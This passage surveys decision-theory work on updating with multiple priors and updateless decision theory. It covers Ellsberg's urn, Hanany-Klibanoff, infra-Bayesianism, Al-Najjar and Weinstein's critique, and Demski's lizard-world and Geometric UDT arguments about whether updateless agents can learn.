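Now suppose that a yellow ball pays nothing. A plan to bet on red is worth $33.33 in every urn, and a plan to bet on black may be worth nothing, so the agent should plan to bet on red. Ellsberg thought reasonable people might well choose red in this game and black in the other. No single prior supports both choices as strict preferences, because red would have to be more probable than black in one game and less probable in the other.

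Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, use this pair of games, with the roles of red and black exchanged, to show that any repair must take account of the excluded outcomes. After learning "not yellow", the agent has the same information and faces the same two bets in both games. A method that uses only the outcomes still possible must therefore rank the bets the same way in both, which conflicts with one of the two plans.

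Their own solution keeps ordinary sets of probabilities, but the plan determines which priors the agent updates. The agent first finds its best plan. When the evidence comes in, it discards the priors that would rate the planned act too low and conditionalizes the rest. In the game with the prize, it can keep the priors for urns with at least 30 black balls. A bet on black then wins at least half the time, while a bet on red may win only a third. In the game without the prize, it can keep the priors for urns with at most 30 black balls, and it bets on red.

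The urn with exactly 30 black balls survives in both games, but Hanany and Klibanoff add a safe option that rules out keeping only that urn and holding the same belief each time. In the present urn, suppose the agent may also decline to bet and take $55 whenever the ball isn't yellow. The best plans stay the same, but to prefer a bet on black to a certain $55, the agent must now drop every urn with fewer than 37 black balls. To prefer a bet on red in the other game, it must drop every urn with more than 24 black balls, so no urn survives in both games.

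They prove that a rule of this kind always exists, provided every prior gives the evidence positive probability, and that one such rule keeps more priors than any other. They also prove that every such rule must depend on which options were available. For an agent with a single prior, by contrast, Bayes' rule is consistent and does not depend on the available options, and it is the only such rule.

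The consistency they achieve protects only the best plan. No method of updating that ends with an ordinary set of probabilities can always preserve the agent's ranking of all its plans. In the game with the prize, for example, the agent at first strictly prefers betting on black to tossing a coin. If it keeps every urn with at least 30 black balls, it ends up indifferent between the two.

Updating every prior separately works for some evidence. It works when combining the probability of the message under one prior with the posterior from another always gives a prior already in the agent's set, a condition Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider call rectangularity. The agent's set would meet this condition if the message were "red" or "not red", since every prior gives "not red" a probability of 2/3. It fails when the message is "not yellow". The urn with no black balls gives that message a probability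 of 1/3, and the urn with 60 gives red a posterior of 1/3. Multiplying the two gives red a probability of 1/9, which would mean the urn has ten red balls, but the agent knows there are 30.

The agent could make itself consistent by adding all such combinations to its set. But one of them gives red a probability of 1, so the lowest value of planning to bet on black would be zero, and the agent would choose red from the beginning.

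### The infra-Bayesian update

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel came to the same problem from the study of learning. Since 2020 they have been developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe completely. Such an agent might hypothesize that every second digit in a sequence is zero and assume nothing about the other digits. This hypothesis corresponds to a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each policy by the distribution that is worst for it.

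The agent's belief state is a set of pairs (*m*, *b*), one for each composition of the urn. Each *m* gives unscaled probabilities for the outcomes that are still possible, and each *b* is a constant that accounts for the expected payoff from the excluded ones. When more evidence arrives, the agent deletes the newly excluded outcomes from each *m* and adds their expected payoff to the corresponding *b*. It then subtracts the same number from every *b* and divides every *m* and *b* by a second number, also the same for all pairs.

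Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1. Let *V*(*f*, *g*) be the agent's original value for receiving *f* on the surviving outcomes and *g* on the excluded ones, and let *V*′(*f*) be its value for *f* after the update. The theory's central identity is

*V*(*f*, *g*) = *V*(0, *g*) + [*V*(1, *g*) − *V*(0, *g*)] · *V*′(*f*).

Only the last factor depends on *f*. As long as the bracket is positive, the update preserves the agent's full ranking of its remaining options, not just its best plan. This doesn't contradict Hanany and Klibanoff's impossibility result, which applies to agents whose updated beliefs are an ordinary set of probabilities, which cannot store the constant.

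The bracket replaces the probability of the evidence in Bayes' theorem, and with a single prior it equals that probability. With a set of priors, it also depends on the payoffs. For the message "not yellow", it is 1 if yellow pays $100 and 1/3 if yellow pays nothing, so it measures how much is still at stake more than how likely the message was. The updated values therefore rank the bets correctly but don't forecast the winnings. In the game where yellow pays nothing, the updated value of betting $100 on red is $100, although the agent may have only one chance in three of winning.

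An agent can also assign ordinary probabilities to several of these hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel prove that it should then update much as in Bayes' theorem, multiplying the weight of each hypothesis by its bracket. If nothing the agent does makes a difference under a hypothesis, that hypothesis gets a weight of zero.

Kosoy has acknowledged that an economics paper, Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1991), already contained an equivalent update rule, and regards the link with learning theory as the main novelty.

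The constant was easy to find for the urn because the agent has no choice to make after yellow. When the agent does have a choice, the constant depends on its plan. Suppose the agent sees a fair coin land and must say "heads" or "tails". It considers two sets of rules possible. Under the matching rules, it gets $1 for naming the side that came up and nothing otherwise. Under the contrary rules, it gets 50 cents on tails whatever it says, but on heads it gets $1 for saying "tails" and nothing for saying "heads". The best plan is to always say "tails", which is worth at least 50 cents on average under either set of rules.

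The coin lands heads. Each answer now pays $1 under one set of rules and nothing under the other, so an agent that looks only at heads is indifferent. An agent that keeps the constants adds what it expected from tails, 50 cents under the matching rules and 25 cents under the contrary ones:

| Answer on heads | Matching rules | Contrary rules | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | $1.00 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
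| "Tails" | $0.50 | $0.75 | $0.50 |

If the agent had foolishly planned to say "heads" on tails, the constant for the matching rules would be zero. The lowest values would then be 25 cents for "heads" and nothing for "tails", so it should say "heads" now.

Omega's coin needs one more device, because the payoff on tails depends on what the agent does on heads. The agent treats Omega's two possible predictions as two hypotheses and imagines an unlimited reward for proving a prediction wrong. It judges acts by the worst case, so it never counts on that reward. If it pays on heads, the worst case is that Omega predicted payment, which is worth the same $4,950 as before. If it refuses, the worst case is that Omega predicted refusal, which is worth nothing. So the agent pays, even though it has updated on heads.

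The device fails for the transparent boxes if the predictor never makes a mistake in filling them. An agent that the predictor wrongly expects to take both boxes finds the large one empty, so it never gets the chance to prove the prediction wrong. Any chance of finding the million anyway would restore the right answer. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a newer introduction to the theory, covers both problems and includes a version of the boxes with a little noise. It uses ordinary sets of distributions for most of the theory and more general objects for these cases.

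### Should a lost prize affect a belief?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that a rational agent shouldn't behave in any of these ways. They hold that beliefs should change only in response to facts, so once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, what a yellow ball would have paid is no longer relevant.

They press the point with a sunk-cost example from an earlier version, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008). Adapted to this urn, the example lets the agent pay before the draw for a $100 prize if the ball is yellow. If the prize costs $30, buying it and planning to bet on black is worth $36.67 after the cost, against $33.33 for betting on red without it. The agent buys the prize, hears "not yellow" and bets on black. If the prize costs $40, the agent doesn't buy it, hears "not yellow" and bets on red. The agent's choice of colour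 therefore depends on whether it has already spent money, although economics students are taught to ignore sunk costs.

An agent that updates every prior separately avoids this problem but has others. Suppose it can either accept a fixed bet on red that also pays the prize for yellow, or pay $1 to choose its colour after the message. If it doesn't foresee its change of mind, it pays the dollar intending to bet on black, but after the message it bets on red. It ends up $1 poorer than with the fixed bet, whichever ball comes out. If it foresees the change and has no coin to toss, it will pay up to $33.33 to place its bet without hearing the message.

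An agent that keeps to its plan has neither problem, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that Hanany and Klibanoff's rule for doing this distorts the agent's beliefs. Two agents with the same set of priors hear the same message, and one concludes that the urn holds at least 30 black balls and the other that it holds at most 30. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also find the rule circular, since an agent is supposed to use its beliefs to find the best act, but here it needs the best act to find its beliefs. Nor can the agent save itself work by waiting to see what happens, as an agent with one prior can. Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011), in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, later supplied algorithms that are easy to run, but these still take the available options or the best plan as an input.

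Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that Ellsberg's choices are a mistake. They argue that people are often right to be suspicious of a bet when somebody else may have rigged the odds, but carry the habit over to an urn that nobody has rigged. An agent with one prior doesn't make this mistake. If it thinks each unknown ball is as likely to be black as yellow, both plans are worth $66.67 and it loses nothing by switching.

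The critique appeared with several replies in a special issue of *Economics and Philosophy* (2009). In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agreed that existing theories hadn't shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational. But he argued that a rational agent in this position looks for robust choices, and that what counts as robust depends on context, so the agent may legitimately break the usual rules of consistency. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein granted that the Bayesian method doesn't explain what makes a belief reasonable.

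The charge of distortion is a good objection to a rule that discards priors because of a lost prize, if the remaining priors are meant to represent the agent's beliefs about the urn. It is much weaker against the pairs, because their probabilities depend only on the original priors and the evidence. Rescaling those probabilities gives red a posterior between 1/3 and 1 in both games. The prize affects only the constants, which describe payoffs rather than the ball.

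Small side bets support this reading. Suppose a passer-by, who appears only after the agent learns "not yellow", sells tickets that pay $1 if the ball is a given colour. An agent about to bet $100 on black will pay up to 33 cents for a ticket on red and nothing for a ticket on black. These prices match the lowest posterior probability of each colour, and the agent would pay the same in the game without the prize.

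But with a set of priors, the value of even a tiny bet can depend on the rest of the problem. The prices are correct because the agent's main plan is worth the same whatever the urn contains. If somebody forced it to bet on red in the game with the prize, its worst case would be the urn with 60 black balls, and it would pay up to 67 cents for the ticket on black as insurance.

A critic can still deny that the constants should influence the choice of colour. The $66.67 is an average over all the draws, including the yellow ones. If the urn holds no black balls, an agent that hears "not yellow" and bets on black is certain to lose, though it would have won if the ball had been yellow. People who refuse to pay Omega for a gain they would have received only if the coin had landed tails will think this is a poor reason to bet on black.

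## Repeated offers and the lizard world: can an agent judge by its prior for ever and still learn?

"Learning" can mean responding to each observation as one's best policy directs. Updateless agents plainly learn in this sense, as the updateless engineer does by reading the tester and choosing a part. "Learning" can also mean eventually acting well in the world one is actually in, even after starting with a poor idea of it. People disagree about whether updateless agents can be relied on to learn in this second sense.

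In separable problems, updateless agents judge by their prior forever and still learn. Suppose such an agent predicts the tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and earns a logarithmic score as it did with the urn. Its prior gives only 1% to the truth and 99% to the coin landing heads 30% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by 7/3, and each tail multiplies them by 3/7. After 50 tosses with 35 heads, the odds are about 230,000 to 1 in favour of the truth, and the policy that is best by the prior reports a probability of heads of almost exactly 70%.

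When a problem isn't separable, the prior can keep its influence however much evidence comes in.

### The same toss every week

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024), where UDT stands for updateless decision theory, begins with a case in which Omega repeatedly asks an agent for money. The coin has landed heads, Omega asks for $100, and the agent pays. A week later Omega asks again, explains that it is still using the same toss, and says it will ask every week for ever. Had the coin landed tails, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 for every week in which it predicted that the agent would pay on heads.

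Each weekly payment is worth $4,950 by the prior, so an updateless agent never stops paying. If it discounts money by 1% a week, which keeps the total finite, the policy of always paying is worth $495,000. If the coin landed heads, the agent has given away $10,000 after 100 weeks, and it has known since the first visit that it would get nothing back. Demski suspects that many readers who would pay once will feel foolish by then.

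The repetition adds less than it seems to, because the agent learns nothing new after the first visit. Omega might as well have come once and asked for a weekly payment for life. Dai, who sees nothing wrong with paying for ever, wasn't persuaded by the example, and Demski later granted that it mostly persuades people who already share the intuition.

A more instructive comparison is with a game in which Omega tosses a new coin every week. Over 100 weeks, an agent that always pays on heads ends up behind only if all 100 tosses land heads, because a single tails brings in more than 99 payments cost. An agent that came to pay in the new-coin game and refuse in the earlier one would do well in its actual world in both. A fully updateless agent pays in both games, and a fully updateful one refuses in both.

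Omega can also replace the coin with a binary digit of π. An agent that hasn't worked out the digit gives each value 50%, so the calculation is the same as before. But the digit could never have had the other value, so the agent is paying for the sake of a mathematically impossible world. Some people who would keep paying on the coin for ever refuse here. The two cases are more alike than they look, because the coin has also landed one way, and the 50% described only what the agent knew.

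### Lizards with an interest in boilers

In Demski's second case, which doesn't depend on repetition, an agent's prior gives a 50% chance of ending up on Earth and a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they reward the agent handsomely if its policy is to refuse Omega on Earth. An updateless agent with this prior will refuse Omega on Earth whenever the lizards offer more than Omega does. The lizards resemble No-mega, who paid people for refusing Omega, but Demski uses them to make a point about learning. An agent on Earth can see that there are no lizards around, but it will keep refusing Omega however long it looks.

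A lizard world can change the agent's choice even if its prior probability is far below 50%, and the lizards could reward a policy for something more ordinary than dealing with Omega. Suppose the engineer's prior gives 0.1% to a lizard world that contains no boilers, where the lizards pay a bonus of $12,000 if the engineer's policy for Earth is to fit a new pump after a red light. On Earth, a policy of fitting the board after red is worth $12 more than one of fitting the pump, or $11.99 when weighted by 99.9%. The bonus is worth 0.001 × $12,000 = $12, so the updateless engineer fits the pump.

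An engineer looking at a boiler knows that this is Earth. The updateless engineer is as sure of it as anyone, and would turn down a one-cent ticket that paid $1 if the lizards were real. If the lizards offer the bonus separately for each boiler, the same calculation applies to every job in the engineer's career. Out of 1,000 boilers, about 600 will show red, and the pump will fix 240 of those, while the board would have fixed 360. The customers lose about $12,000 in total.

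A smaller prior probability helps only if the lizards can't raise the bonus to match:

| Prior probability of the lizard world | Bonus above which the engineer fits the pump |
|---|---|
| 10% | $108 |
| 1% | $1,188 |
| 0.1% | $11,988 |
| 1 in a million | about $12 million |

A broad prior may also contain a second kind of lizard, who pays for fitting the board, and the two kinds of offer could cancel out. When a reader raised this, Demski agreed that he had overstated how common the problem would be, though he doesn't expect the offers to cancel exactly. If the second kind has a probability of 0.09% and offers the same bonus, the engineer obeys the first kind once the bonus passes about $120,000.

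The lizard example also casts doubt on the common claim that updateless decision theory solves problems such as Omega's. The claim assumes that the agent's prior matches the probabilities in the story and contains nothing else that could affect the choice. Demski points out that a real agent has to discover which problem it faces. To do that, it needs a broad prior, perhaps one that gives some weight to every world a computer could simulate, and such a prior can include the lizard world.

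### Would an updateful agent do any better?

Dai replied that a bad prior can lead any agent to choose badly. Someone may think it likely that a god who never intervenes will reward people after death for not eating apples. They will avoid apples for life, even if they conditionalize on everything they see. If a reasonable prior would solve this problem, Dai asked, why wouldn't it also solve the problem with the lizards?

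Demski accepts the comparison but thinks that updateless agents have the lizard problem as well as the apple problem, and that the lizard problem is harder to fix. Evidence can lower an updateful agent's probability for the god, and a trainer can correct its estimates of how well things will turn out. Neither remedy changes the lizards' prior probability, which is all that matters to an updateless agent. A preference for simple hypotheses may not help much either, because lizards who reward the same conduct in every world are simple to describe. Demski is somewhat reassured by the possibility that utility has an upper limit, because lizards who spread their rewards over many worlds would then have less to offer for conduct on Earth.

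Suppose the god in Dai's example also makes it rain every Friday. After a dry Friday, an updateful agent knows that there is no such god and eats an apple. An updateless agent does the same, because a policy of eating apples only after a dry Friday never breaks the god's rule in the god's world, where every Friday is wet. It will keep abstaining only if the god punishes people for what they would have done after a dry Friday. The lizards judge the agent in this way. So Dai is right that some bad hypotheses cause problems for both kinds of agent, but an updateless agent can also keep acting to satisfy hypotheses it has refuted.

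Demski imagines a defender of updateless agents who accepts this but denies that anything has gone wrong. The defender insists that such an agent departs from what is best on Earth only when it has a good reason. Demski answers that a reason supplied by the prior is good only if the prior is good. The defender replies that an agent has no better description of reality than its own prior.

But people often trust beliefs other than their own current ones. Alice can think Bob is better informed than she is without knowing what he believes, and she can expect the same of her later self. The interlocutor would have her keep her prior, treat Bob's opinions as one more observation, and plan a response to each set of opinions he might hold. Her prior would then have to cover every such set, and Bob's opinions may be as detailed as hers. An agent with unlimited memory could perhaps do this, but a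 limited agent may have to adopt the better beliefs when it encounters them.

### Letting the standpoint lag behind

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes one compromise, Eventual Learning, which moves the standpoint of evaluation forward after a delay. Let *P*<sub>*t*</sub> be the beliefs an agent would have at time *t* if it had conditionalized on everything it had seen so far. At time *t*, the agent follows the policy that is best according to *P*<sub>*f*(*t*)</sub>, where *f*(*t*) may be much earlier than *t* but grows without limit. An ordinary updateless agent keeps *f*(*t*) at zero, before any evidence, and a fully updateful one sets it equal to *t*.

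Suppose the standpoint is always 52 weeks old. If Omega keeps using the same toss, the agent pays $5,200 over 52 weeks and then stops, because its standpoint now includes having seen heads. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the latest toss is always too recent to count, so the agent keeps paying and gets rich. An engineer with this rule would obey the lizards for a year after seeing the first boiler and then start fitting boards.

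The agent is no longer satisfied with its own rule. Before the toss, it can foresee that it will stop paying after a year, which is a costly mistake by its prior. With the same 1% discount, it would pay up to about $293,500 for a contract that made it carry on. It also loses to an Omega who shows the coin and waits more than a year before asking for money. A delay that grows with age, such as half the agent's life so far, protects an older agent better against this, but an older agent will then take longer to disregard any lizards it has only recently ruled out.

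Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning. His definition sets no minimum delay, so even a fully updateful agent meets it.

Demski also considers keeping the updateless rule but restricting the prior so that, for every later standpoint *P*<sub>*n*</sub>, there is a time after which everything the agent does is also best by *P*<sub>*n*</sub>. A prior that gave other worlds only a limited stake in what the agent does here might achieve this. But the agent would then treat lizard worlds as impossible, and Demski concedes that nothing in reality forbids them. He compares the restriction to the common assumption in learning theory that the environment contains no deadly traps. If any door might kill whoever opens it, an agent can't learn what is behind the doors by trying them.

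### Revising the prior

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) starts from a different defect. A prior may leave out a possibility because the agent has never thought of it, and conditionalization can't add it.

They use a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor, who works out her policy and plays the best response to it. Alice scores 0 if she drives on and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor drives on, and −10 if they crash. She has only considered rational predictors, who swerve for anyone sure to drive on, so she plans to drive on. Then the predictor drives straight at her, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors might be crazy and drive on whatever she does.

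A closed-minded updateless agent would ignore the new idea and keep its plan. An open-minded one asks what probability it should have given crazy predictors at the start, had it thought of them, and follows the policy that is best under this revised prior. If Alice settles on 50%, driving on is worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves. If she settles on 5%, driving on is worth only −0.5, so she drives on.

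In the second case she drives on even though she is certain to crash, like the updateless driver in the earlier game of Chicken. Open-minded agents correct their priors for what they had overlooked, but they don't conditionalize those priors on their observations.

Others can manipulate an agent that revises its prior. Suppose a rational predictor knows that Alice would settle on 50%. It can drive at her to make her consider crazy predictors, and she will swerve and score −1, whereas a closed-minded driver would have scored 0. Macé and colleagues describe a variant that returns to the old plan whenever revising it would leave the agent open to such manipulation. But the old plan is worth −5 by Alice's revised prior, so they prefer the exploitable version.

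Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *open minded updatelessness* thought that it would restart the race to commit, because agents who can change each other's priors by behaving outrageously have a motive to do so early. The authors replied that the manipulator only draws attention to something Alice would have wanted to consider from the start, and that a fully aware Alice would have swerved as well. This is convincing if she can work out the right prior probability of crazy predictors without using the manipulator's behavior as evidence. If that behavior persuades her that they are common, she is updating on it.

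The proposal therefore needs a way to set the revised prior, which Macé and colleagues leave open. According to one popular principle, the new possibility should receive some probability without changing the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. Critics object that a new idea can also be evidence about the old ones. Meacham met a similar difficulty in choosing an agent's initial credences.

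Even after discovering new possibilities, the engineer must still take account of lizards that were in the prior from the beginning, unless the engineer revises the prior on reflection. According to the paper, agents should plausibly be able to do this. The engineer might notice that nothing favours these lizards over the opposite kind, and lower their probability to match. That would correct the reasoning behind the prior. But if lizards just seem far-fetched after a lifetime among boilers, the engineer has let evidence change the standpoint, much as Eventual Learning does but without a timetable.

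### Puppies, rainbows and a bargain

*Geometric UDT* (Demski 2025) offers a more exact compromise, with an example about values. People build a machine to fill the universe with whatever humans value, which is either puppies or rainbows, with 50% probability each. The machine will be able to tell which within seconds. Rainbows are worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and puppies are worth only 90 if humans value puppies, because they are harder to make.

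With ordinary values, the best policy according to the prior is to find out what humans value and make it. Now suppose that humans also care about what happens in other possible worlds. If they value rainbows, they also want rainbows made in the world where humans value puppies, and vice versa. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors".

| Policy | Value by the prior, ordinary values | Value by the prior, nosy values |
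|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans value in each world | 95 | 95 |

With nosy values, an updateless machine makes rainbows even when it is certain that humans value puppies.

Demski's solution is to have the two hypotheses bargain. Each is guaranteed at least what an updateful agent would give it, which is 100 for the rainbow hypothesis and 90 for the puppy hypothesis. The machine then chooses the policy with the largest product of gains above these levels, which economists call the Nash bargaining solution. Here neither hypothesis can gain unless the other loses, so the machine makes what humans value in each world. Judged by the prior, this policy's expected value is 5 points below the maximum, but the machine never abandons the hypothesis that turns out to be true.

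One reader objected that if it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which world is real, there is no point in finding out, and the machine should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make. Demski answered that this would be right if the 50% figures fully described what people want. If people have definite values that they can't yet state, they are better off with a machine that serves those values, whatever they are. The reply is attractive, but accepting it means giving up maximizing expected value by the original prior, which was the usual argument for being updateless.

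The bargain also has technical faults. If two hypotheses rank policies in exactly opposite orders, no policy benefits both, and the product of gains can't rise above zero even when every other hypothesis would gain. The bargain also fits Omega's game badly, because if heads and tails bargain as separate hypotheses, heads can only lose by paying, so the agent refuses even the first request. Demski's 2024 essay avoided this by assuming that each side would have nothing without an agreement. If the agent starts with $500 and Omega will visit five times, it then maximizes the product of its final wealth on heads and on tails. It pays twice, since $300 × $20,500 is slightly more than $200 × $30,500.

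The search for a compromise was still going on in 2026. LessWrong's summary *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May of that year, describes an approach that "seeks to combine" the advantages of both kinds of agent.

### Calculation as evidence

Another weakness of a limited agent's prior is that the agent formed it before doing much mathematics. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) discusses agents that use logical induction, a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them with further computation. Early on, these probabilities can be almost anything. An agent that kept judging by those early probabilities could follow a bad policy for ever because of a calculation it hadn't yet done.

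A natural remedy is to be updateless about observations and updateful about calculations. Such an agent pays Omega after a coin toss, but refuses when the offer depends on a digit of π that it has already worked out. It never has a motive to avoid thinking, which removes one reason to rush into commitments. Judged by its early probabilities, it loses an expected $4,950 whenever Omega uses a digit, but supporters expect such offers to be rare, and an agent that expected one could commit to paying beforehand.

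Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updatelessness about logic, doubts that anyone can draw this line sharply. He appeals to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who denied that there is a clear boundary between truths that depend on meaning alone and truths about the world. The agent in Christiano's bet learned some mathematics by looking at a display, and it isn't obvious which kind of evidence that was. Supporters reply that a designer can stipulate the boundary by counting whatever arrives through the agent's sensors as an observation. This rule is workable, if somewhat arbitrary. It would make the display an observation, but the same sum done in the agent's own processor would be a calculation.

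Soto's more serious worry is that, as in Chicken, others can exploit an agent whose acts depend on what it learns, even when it learns by pure thought. Binding itself beforehand doesn't solve the problem, because the agent would have to choose what to bind itself to before thinking much about it.

Since no general rule determines which facts are safe to update on, Soto would rather study which trade-offs suit our particular world and priors. Demski agrees that an agent can't have both benefits in a single decision, but points out that it can over a long series of decisions, for example by accepting Omega's repeated offer only a limited number of times.

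Demski and colleagues show how far an updateless agent can use evidence without changing its standpoint. Omega now asks for $10 on heads and offers $100 on tails. The coin has an unknown bias, with every degree of bias equally likely, and the agent watches some practice tosses first. In one version, Omega predicts what the agent would do on heads after the practice tosses it actually saw. The agent should then pay as long as the probability of heads is below 10/11. The probability reaches exactly 10/11 after nine heads in nine practice tosses. After ten heads in ten, it is 11/12 and the agent refuses. In the other version, Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, and the agent pays regardless of which ones it saw.

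So the agent uses the practice tosses as an updateful agent would if Omega takes them into account in its prediction, but not otherwise. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat its calculations in the same way, so that a terrible prior does little harm. They haven't found conditions that guarantee this. It isn't even clear what should count as an observation when an agent merely thinks for longer.

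Kosoy, whose infra-Bayesian agents judge acts by the worst case over a set of priors, writes in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that nobody can be perfectly updateless and also learn. She accepts a division in which agents rely on the prior about physics and learn about logic. Her standard for learning is low regret, which means falling only slightly short of the best policy for the environment. In AXRP's podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she explained that such guarantees extend to agents with sets of priors. She believes her version of the condition implies something like Eventual Learning, but hasn't yet proved it.

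Her division would let an agent stop paying for the digit of π while still paying for the coin. It doesn't obviously help the engineer, because whether lizards exist is a question about physics.

### What would a designer want?

In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (Wyeth 2025), Cole Wyeth argues that the trouble comes from valuing consistency too highly. He asks how far back an updateless agent should go to find its prior. On the strongest view, it should go back to before it existed and assume nothing about the universe beyond what pure reason could supply. Wyeth would instead have an agent make its commitments from everything it knows at the time, by applying evidential decision theory to the choice of a policy. The agent would then do well in problems like Newcomb's as long as it anticipated them.

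He admits this could go wrong in the same way. An agent that could rewrite itself from its creation might do so at once, while it still knew almost nothing. He calls the scheme "ramshackle" and suspects there may be no single tidy theory to replace it.

Later in 2025 Wyeth argued that designers should want an agent that updates at least until it knows what they know. An updateless agent with a broad prior makes sacrifices for worlds its designers already know aren't real. If they know there are no lizards but build a robot engineer whose prior allows for them, it will fit the wrong part after every red light. Even if the robot's prior were good enough for it to prosper, it would still make sacrifices for worlds its designers don't believe in. They could deny it the means to rewrite itself until it knows what they know, or try to give it a prior that makes early commitments look unattractive.

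The case for updatelessness starts with the argument that many updateful agents would choose to become updateless if they could, so their designers might as well build them that way. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent which chooses a whole policy by its prior never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, provided that its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour. The original agent could do anything its rewritten version would do by following a different policy. A robot could even go through the motions of soldering its own circuits and then act as if it had changed them.

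They don't find this result satisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee. Their second theorem covers agents that choose one act at a time, but it needs much stronger assumptions, including that the agent can judge how good its later choices will be without knowing what they are.

These theorems don't resolve Wyeth's complaint, because they measure a policy's value by the agent's own prior. By that measure, an engineer in the service of lizards would also see no reason to change. An updateful agent that decides to stop updating has a reason to stop from that moment on, keeping everything it has learned, but no reason to return to an earlier, more ignorant standpoint. Designers who copied this agent would build an updateless agent with a well-informed prior.

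Demski's interlocutor suggests that people should give a machine exactly their own prior, neither broader nor better informed. But people can't state their own priors, so the machine would have to infer that prior by studying them. Suppose it narrows the choice to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster by the standards of the other. If it averaged the two and judged by the average for ever, it could bring about the disaster even after it had found out which prior was theirs. The interlocutor agrees that the machine should update about which prior people have.
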